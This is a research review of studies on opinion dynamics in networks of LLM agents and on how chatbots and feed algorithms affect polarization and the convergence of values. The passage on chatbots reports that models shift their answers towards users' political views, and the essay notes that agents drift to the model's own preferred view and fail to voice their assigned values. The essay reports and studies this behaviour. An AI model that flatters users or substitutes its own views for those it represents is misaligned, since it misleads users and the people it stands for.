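In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran networks of 20 agents, based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 80 rounds. The eight topics included Bitcoin, euthanasia and veganism, and each agent started out for, against or neutral. The agents usually came to agree. For example, the standard deviation of their opinions about Bitcoin, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1.

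The agents didn't agree on the weighted average of starting opinions that the DeGroot model predicts. Its predictions of whether agents would end up for, neutral or against were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that started mostly in favour could turn against it. With veganism, the bias was in favour.

The network did affect how fast agents agreed. Disagreement halved in about the time that the second-largest eigenvalue of the influence weights implies. This match is less impressive because the prompts told agents how much weight to give their own opinions. In separate runs without those numbers in the prompts, the final spread of opinion was twice as large.

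Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, asked which parts of the classical models such discussions require. They ran groups of 30 agents on Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with climate change, vaccines and gun control as topics, and fitted equations to the results. For Qwen on climate change, the fitted rule was roughly

next opinion = 0.70 × own current opinion + 0.10 × neighbours' average + 0.004 × starting opinion + 0.20 × 0.54.

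Opinions here run from −1 to 1, and every agent is drawn towards 0.54, wherever it started. Adding this pull to the equations cut the error in predicting a group's average opinion by up to 88%. Adding extra attention to like-minded neighbours made almost no difference. Anchoring agents to their assigned opinions also made almost no difference, although the prompts kept reminding them of those opinions. Surveys and experiments on people favour models with anchors, so these agents nearly lack one of the features that best describe human opinion change.

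The fitted rule has the same form as the one for people who listen to a source whose view never changes. The earlier formula for such a source implies that this group's average moves 98% of the way to 0.54. Across all nine combinations of model and topic, the average moves between 88% and 100% of the way to the model's preferred view. The view the agents settle on probably comes mostly from the model's training, so such a simulation isn't good evidence that a population has a stable endpoint. Probine and colleagues add that the prompts and the way opinions are scored may also contribute to the pull.

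### What conversation adds

Agents could end up agreeing without influencing each other if they all drift towards the same view. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, tested this by running the same agents again with each one seeing only its own earlier messages. The 25 agents, which ran on small versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. Equal numbers started on each side, on average 0.70 from neutral on a scale from −1 to 1.

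| What agents read | Variance lost by round ten | Final distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own messages | 44% | 0.60 |
| About six neighbours, mostly nearby on a ring | 70% | 0.74 |
| About seven neighbours, mostly in their own block | 82% | 0.77 |
| All the other agents | 86% | 0.81 |

Agents on their own lost nearly half of their variance, and almost all of that loss occurred the first time they reread what they had written. Conversation then removed roughly half to three-quarters of the remaining variance.

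In 53 of 108 group discussions, every agent that still took a side took the same one, and in 21 of those, all 25 agents held the most extreme position on the scale. Averaging would have brought these balanced groups to neutral, and agents on their own became more moderate, so the agents in groups seem to have reinforced one another's views. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) also reports that some model families end up with opinions outside the range they started with, which averaging can't produce.

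Qiu and colleagues found extreme agreement in a simulation that accompanied their lock-in theorem. One hundred agents running on GPT-4.1 nano consulted a single authority, played by the same model, for 200 rounds. The authority read all the agents' statements and combined them into one, which it sent back. In the prompts, the researchers described the authority as an expert and told the agents how much to trust it. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included population decline and the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

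On all four topics, the agents ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions about Ginsburg started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and finished around 0.9. The scale may exaggerate how extreme the agents became, because some moved to hedged statements, for example that population decline benefits future generations if societies manage it well.

An authority that only reported the average would have left a balanced group near 0.5, so these agents could have been moved by the feedback between agents and authority, GPT-4.1 nano's own opinions, or both. A control like the one Fadel and colleagues used could distinguish these two causes. The simulation also gave agents no new evidence, so it can't show whether they would have resisted such evidence.

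### Populations that stayed divided

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate for 100 rounds whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Agents held opinions on a seven-point scale and started at one end or the other. After hearing an argument, an agent could accept it and move one step closer, reject it and move one step away, or ignore it. The researchers varied homophily and the size of the minority.

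With half the agents on each side, those running on a small Llama model moved towards agreeing that it was the same ship. They did so within about 20 rounds when most contacts were between the two sides, and more slowly as homophily increased. When agents met only their own side, several different opinions remained at the end. Agents running on a small Gemma model stayed split into two equal, extreme camps for all 100 rounds, whatever the level of homophily.

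The division among Gemma's agents lasted because they hardly ever changed their opinions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can preserve a division that researchers created, but not how a society becomes divided. When Cau and colleagues told agents what their neighbours thought, even Gemma's agents changed their opinions if the two sides had enough contact.

Llama's agents responded to that information in a way that people probably wouldn't. When only ten of the 100 agents started out agreeing with the statement, most of the population ended up agreeing, except when the two sides never met. In an averaging model, those ten would have needed about five-sixths of all the influence to bring everyone to "agree". A general tendency to agree with statements is a more likely explanation than the influence of those ten. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of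 Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) studied two-agent dialogues on 12 topics and found that some models leaned towards agreeing with both a statement and its negation.

The strong biases in the earlier experiments may partly reflect older or smaller models. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, started groups at different average opinions to test whether this affected the result. On debatable claims, such as ones about remote work and nuclear power, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other recent models ended close to their starting average. On whether the earth is flat, GPT-5.5 and Claude ended about 46 points lower on a 100-point scale than averaging would have left them. Brockers and colleagues likewise found that interaction mattered more, relative to bias, in the two most capable models they tested.

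But these newer models also differ from one another. When Yang had groups of six agents exchange written arguments instead of ratings, agents in the GPT-5.5 and Claude groups converged to within about 5 points of each other, while those in the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed about 60 to 75 points apart. DeepSeek had been the most responsive of the five to a single neighbour's rating, so testing one agent can give the wrong idea of how a group will behave.

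None of Yang's models moved away from a hostile neighbour's opinion. Two communities with different opinions grew closer by default, but the gap stayed the same when the prompts told agents to favour information that confirmed their views. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations with 100 agents each and found that societies with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinions but were less separated into camps. Researchers can thus get consensus or lasting division from similar simulations by changing the model or a few lines of the prompt.

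### Comparisons with people

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers put 2,788 Americans into groups of four to discuss one of 107 divisive topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each person privately rated their opinion before and after meeting the other three one at a time. In each meeting, they wrote a short post and chatted for four minutes.

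The researchers then had language models play the same people, using their personal details, starting opinions, reasons and first posts. The simulated groups converged much more than the real ones. Training three small models on some of the human conversations narrowed the difference, even for new groups and new topics, but the models' opinions still didn't change quite as people's did. Even a simulation that matched these discussions perfectly would have been tested only on half an hour of conversation among strangers.

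In a study by Wang and colleagues, cited in *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), language-model agents tracked observed polarization more closely than the Friedkin-Johnsen and bounded-confidence models did. However, according to *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the study's original setup showed agents the views of neighbours with similar beliefs, so the designers had built in one possible cause of division.

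The closest evidence on values comes from *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, by Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026). They based about 1,200 agents on respondents to the World Values Survey and placed each on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. The agents, running on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or a small Gemma model, each had about six conversations on subjects such as the retirement age and automation.

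Depending on the model, only 32% to 45% of agents clearly expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. After that, 2% to 6% changed. A researcher who measured only change over time could conclude that the agents' values were as stable as those of adults in panel surveys, even though many agents had never expressed their assigned values. The share of agents with moderate positions on both scales fell from 20% to between 7% and 13%. These figures are approximate because another language model judged which values each agent expressed.

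These simulations are weak evidence about whether people's values converge. The agents are copies of one model, so they may agree because of opinions they all got from it, and people have no such common source. The simulations are more useful for finding possible mechanisms that researchers can then test on people.

### Networks that include AI agents

The same experiments are direct evidence about networks in which AI agents act as themselves rather than simulating people. A bias that makes a simulation of people inaccurate has a real influence when the agents post on social media, advise one another or vote on a decision. For example, if twenty-five agents reach one position through discussion, they give a decision-maker little more information than a single agent would.

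To see how such agents might affect people, suppose people have an anchoring of 0.1, give AI accounts a weight of 0.05 and divide the rest among themselves. Accounts that all held one view and never changed it would move people's average opinion a third of the way towards that view. If the accounts listened only to people, and responded to them as Qwen's agents responded to their neighbours on climate change, they would move the average a quarter of the way towards the model's preferred view.

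People may give AI agents less weight than they give each other. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes mixed debates in which people were six times more likely than the agents to influence another person's opinion, and the agents changed their views more often than people did. Those agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, though, and more recent chatbots have out-argued expert debaters.

Agents can also spread arguments without moving opinions much. Berjawi (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, placed agents with a fixed position among neutral ones. The agents' justifications became very similar even in some groups where their numerical opinions shifted only moderately. If such messages filled people's feeds, people might hear fewer kinds of reasons even if polls showed little change in opinion.

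These results are a particular problem for the proposal in *Habermolt* that AI representatives should deliberate on people's behalf. If many representatives fail to express the values of the people they stand for, and the others drift towards the model's own view, they could reach an agreement that few of those people would accept.

Changing the prompts helps only a little. The best of three methods that Fadel and colleagues tried showed each agent the arguments in two different orders, and let it change its position only if both orders moved it in the same direction. This doubled the variance that remained after ten rounds, but the groups still lost most of their starting variance. Groups that mix models from different companies might do better, since the models have different biases. But Fadel and colleagues cite research on more than 350 models in which different models gave the same wrong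 answers far more often than expected by chance, so even a mixed group may be less varied than it looks.

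## Evidence from chat logs and social media feeds

Records of real use avoid two problems with simulations and experiments. Simulated agents may not change their minds as people do, and most volunteers who debate a chatbot in an experiment would not have done so on their own. Chat logs contain what people chose to ask an AI, and social media companies have used algorithms for years to select what their users read. Some researchers have also randomly changed real people's feeds, which lets them separate the effect of the feed from its users' habits.

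### Did people's messages to ChatGPT become less varied?

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of their lock-in hypothesis in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year. They used a free website that passed their messages to OpenAI's models. If people and chatbots reinforce each other's ideas, the ideas in users' own messages should become less varied over time. This decline in variety should also speed up whenever OpenAI introduces a version trained on newer human data.

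The researchers discarded 97,809 conversations that mostly looked like automated use. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad clusters nearer the root. Most of their tests used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

To measure variety, they considered pairs of concepts drawn at random from users' messages and found the smallest cluster that contained both. Unrelated concepts share only a very large cluster. The formula amounts to

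variety = 1 − log(average of tree size / cluster size) / log(tree size).

Variety is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if every pair shared a cluster of 1,000. Because the formula averages before it takes the logarithm, even a small share of identical pairs lowers variety a lot. If 99% of pairs were unrelated and 1% were identical, variety would be only 0.33. Variety could therefore fall because a few subjects became very popular, even if the rest of the conversation stayed as broad as before.

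Over the year, the variety of value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, variety fell for both models. People may have used the two models for different tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that this wouldn't explain such a large difference on moral and political subjects. They also suggest that variety can rise because people discover more uses for a chatbot.

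### What happened when new versions arrived

The second test used a regression-kink design, which checks whether a trend changes slope at a given date. If variety rises by 0.01 a month before a new version arrives and by 0.002 a month afterwards, it is still rising, but the trend has bent downwards. Most other influences, such as the gradual arrival of new kinds of users, change smoothly and so shouldn't bend the trend on that date.

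The data covered three version changes, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. The trend in the researchers' main measure bent downwards at all three, but other measures gave less consistent results. At the second GPT-3.5 change, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant downward bend, and one bent upwards.

A change in who was using the site could still explain these bends, so Qiu and colleagues also compared the messages that each of the most active 1% of users sent before and after updates. All six estimates pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant, and both used measures that the researchers considered secondary because those measures ignore how closely different topics are related. All six estimates also use the same people's messages, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

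Several other things could have caused the bends:

- A new version differs from the old one in more than its training data. If it is better at programming or more reluctant to discuss politics, people will ask it different things.
- Something else may have happened at about the same time, such as an election or a change to the website.
- A trend that was already curving can look like one that bends at a particular date.
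- Users may have taken some of their questions to another company's chatbot, though Qiu and colleagues point out that rival releases didn't coincide with these updates.

The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why variety dropped. Their data had a four-month gap for GPT-4, and they assume that people on this website used ChatGPT much as everyone else did.

Even a clear result would reveal little about values, because the study measured only which subjects people raised. Two people who ask about abortion from opposite sides may add the same concept to the tree, so a population could become more divided while its messages became less varied. People may also stop asking ChatGPT about religion because they have found a better place to discuss it.

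### Does AI make people's writing and opinions more alike?

There is more direct evidence of sameness in what people produce with AI. For a loss of variety across groups of people who use language models, Qiu and colleagues cite Padmakumar and He (2023) and, on creative ideas, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), among others. For opinions, Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and co-authors of people who used search tools based on language models. But they consider much of the existing evidence unrepresentative of ordinary use because it comes from artificial laboratory tasks.

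When Röttger and colleagues had AI rewrite people's political paragraphs, the new versions were more confident and more optimistic than the originals, whichever side the writer took. Two opponents could therefore start to sound alike and still disagree as much as before. The loss of variety may matter more for readers, who may see fewer of the unusual arguments that could change their minds.

### Do chatbots draw people away from extremes?

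In March 2026, the *Financial Times* published John Burn-Murdoch's analysis "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), Burn-Murdoch compares chatbots to radio and television, which gave elites and experts control over what people heard, and social media to the printing press, which let many more people publish. The philosopher Dan Williams had made a similar argument earlier that month. He built on Dylan Matthews's claim, quoted in Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*, that language models are an "epistemically converging" technology, meaning they bring people's pictures of reality closer together.

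James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, describes and criticises Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, gave half of them opinions based on survey data, and had them discuss politics with leading chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then estimated each simulated user's final opinion by weighting the starting opinion at 80% and the chatbot's reply at 20%, so the estimated changes were not changes in real people's opinions.

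The result depends heavily on the assumption that people move 20% of the way toward a chatbot's view. Averaging views this way guarantees convergence if the chatbot tells everyone the same thing. Two users at 0 and 1 who both hear 0.5 move to 0.1 and 0.9. If they both hear 0.9, they move to 0.18 and 0.98. The gap shrinks by a fifth in both cases, so the calculation would predict convergence even if the chatbot's views were extreme. The analysis can provide evidence about chatbots' views, but their influence on people is an assumption.

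Burn-Murdoch cites a British study by Hackenburg and colleagues for the weight, but Rosen-Birch objects that researchers had instructed the chatbots in that study to persuade people. The study does imply a weight of about one-fifth for people who initially disagreed with the chatbot, though most of the shift had faded a month later. An ordinary chatbot that isn't trying to persuade anyone would probably have less influence per conversation, but people may talk to it far more often.

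Rosen-Birch also objects that the analysis ignores sycophancy. If a chatbot moves halfway towards each user's view before replying, the users at 0 and 1 hear 0.25 and 0.75, and the gap between them shrinks by only a tenth. If it agrees with them completely, the gap doesn't shrink at all. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes a test of 21 language models by researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil. All of the models shifted towards a user's political views when they had information about those views. This suggests that chatbots with long memories could pull users towards a common view less strongly than chatbots that remember nothing about them.

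A chatbot's average position can also hide strong views. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* compares 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. The models' overall partisan preference seems small because their extreme positions on different topics cancel out. For example, a chatbot that scores 0.1 on one issue and 0.9 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.5. Users who followed it would become more alike but not more moderate, because it would draw them towards opposite ends of the scale on the two issues.

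Other critics question the contrast with social media. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (From Arse to Elbow, 2026) objects that Burn-Murdoch gives no evidence that social media is populist, although Language Log notes that Burn-Murdoch's article uses data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) doubts that AI will have a large effect in either direction. It expects that most people will keep reading little political news and that AI will reinforce their existing habits.

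### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the time of the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers ran large experiments that changed consenting users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one experiment that replaced the algorithm's selection with the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, but also more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including their hostility towards the other party, didn't change significantly.

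*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested echo chambers more directly. The experiment, with 23,377 users, compared ordinary feeds with feeds that ranked all content from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side lower. This cut the share of such content from 54% to 36%. It had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

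One reason may be that the treatment changed little of what people heard about politics. Only about 7% of what a typical user saw on Facebook was political, and people also hear about politics from television, friends and other websites. When like-minded posts were reduced, the share from the other side rose only from 21% to 28%, and sources that leaned neither way filled the rest of the space. People also responded more often to the like-minded posts that remained.

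A third experiment removed reshared posts. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that this reduced how much political news people saw but had no significant effect on polarization.

The comparison group in these experiments didn't have a normal feed throughout. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) counts 63 emergency measures and cites an estimate that they cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. The experiment by Guess and colleagues therefore partly compared a chronological feed with an algorithmic one that had less untrustworthy content than usual.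 This mainly affects its findings about misinformation, but it also makes its result on attitudes weaker evidence about ordinary times.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that also tested what happens when people start using one. The experiment randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without the company's involvement. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who had to switch feeds and people who kept the same one.

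| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views to the right on every political question in the table, and by about 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index. Switching it off had no measurable effect. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

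The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and fewer than half as many posts from news organisations. Some people then followed conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. In terms of the averaging models, the algorithm both pushed opinions and changed the influence weights. The effect of a push alone would fade in people with fixed anchors, but a new source that someone hears every day continues to influence their opinions.

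This could explain why the 2020 experiments found no effect. If Facebook's algorithm had already changed whom people followed, removing it for three months would leave most of that influence in place. But Gauthier and colleagues inferred this persistence without observing it, because they didn't switch the algorithm on for a group and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the other group in ways the researchers couldn't measure, including how they respond to an algorithm. Their group was also smaller, with about 1,200 people.

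### Hostile posts and feelings about opponents

Changing how prominently a feed shows certain posts can affect how people feel about their political opponents. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For seven days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

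People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of these posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. But they measured these effects the day after the treatment ended, so the feelings may have returned to normal soon afterwards.

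One treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%, yet their effects were about equally large. Adding hostility may therefore do more harm than removing it does good. Nyhan and colleagues suggested that the same might be true of like-minded content. The estimates are too imprecise to confirm this difference, since either effect could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to more than 4 degrees.

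People can come to dislike their opponents less without changing their own values. The two camps would then remain, but they may find it easier to listen to each other. In a bounded-confidence model, this could eventually bring the camps together, but a ten-day experiment is too short to test that.

### One common pull or separate camps?

None of this evidence establishes that AI is making people's values converge. The evidence on X's algorithm comes closest, since the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts in the political content shown to both Democrats and other users. But the change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. If so, the algorithm widened the gap between the parties on these issues, even though it shifted everyone's feed in the same direction. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

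The evidence for separate camps is also weak. Less than half of what a typical Facebook user saw in 2020 came from the other political side, but only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side. Reducing the content from users' own side had no detectable effect on their opinions. Hostile posts on X did polarize people's feelings, but the experiment didn't show that their positions on issues also moved.

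The direction of the effect seems to depend on the system and who takes up its content, as expected from the models of ranking algorithms. Nobody has yet done the equivalent of the X experiment for chatbots, which would randomly choose which real users get a chatbot and let them have ordinary conversations with it. Until someone does, the claim that chatbots moderate opinion is a guess, plausible for systems that give everyone similar answers but doubtful for systems that adapt to each user.

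### What these studies can't detect

An experiment that changes only a few people's feeds can miss most of an algorithm's effect on society, because everyone else's feeds stay the same. Iyer notes that users with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose own feeds were algorithmic.

Suppose people have an anchoring of 0.1 and otherwise move to the average opinion of their contacts, and an algorithm pushes every user's opinion up by 0.01 each round. Because people also influence one another, the population's average eventually rises by 0.1. If researchers then switch the algorithm off for one person, her opinion falls by only 0.01, because her contacts' opinions are still shifted. The experiment correctly measures the effect on her, but that is only a tenth of the effect on the population.

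Slow change is just as hard to detect. In long-running panel surveys, adults' attitudes drifted by about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, or less than 0.002 in three months. Doubling this rate would be a large effect, but the smallest change in hostility between parties that Nyhan and colleagues could detect was 0.019, about ten times too large. They looked for stronger effects among younger people and newer users and found none. But all their participants were adults, and a feed or chatbot might matter most to children who are still forming their first views.

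Longer experiments could help researchers study slow change. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomise features of their chatbots and follow users over time. An experiment on whole towns could compare more exposure to AI with less, but not with none, because even people in a town without chatbots would read news that journalists wrote with AI and vote for politicians who used it to draft speeches.
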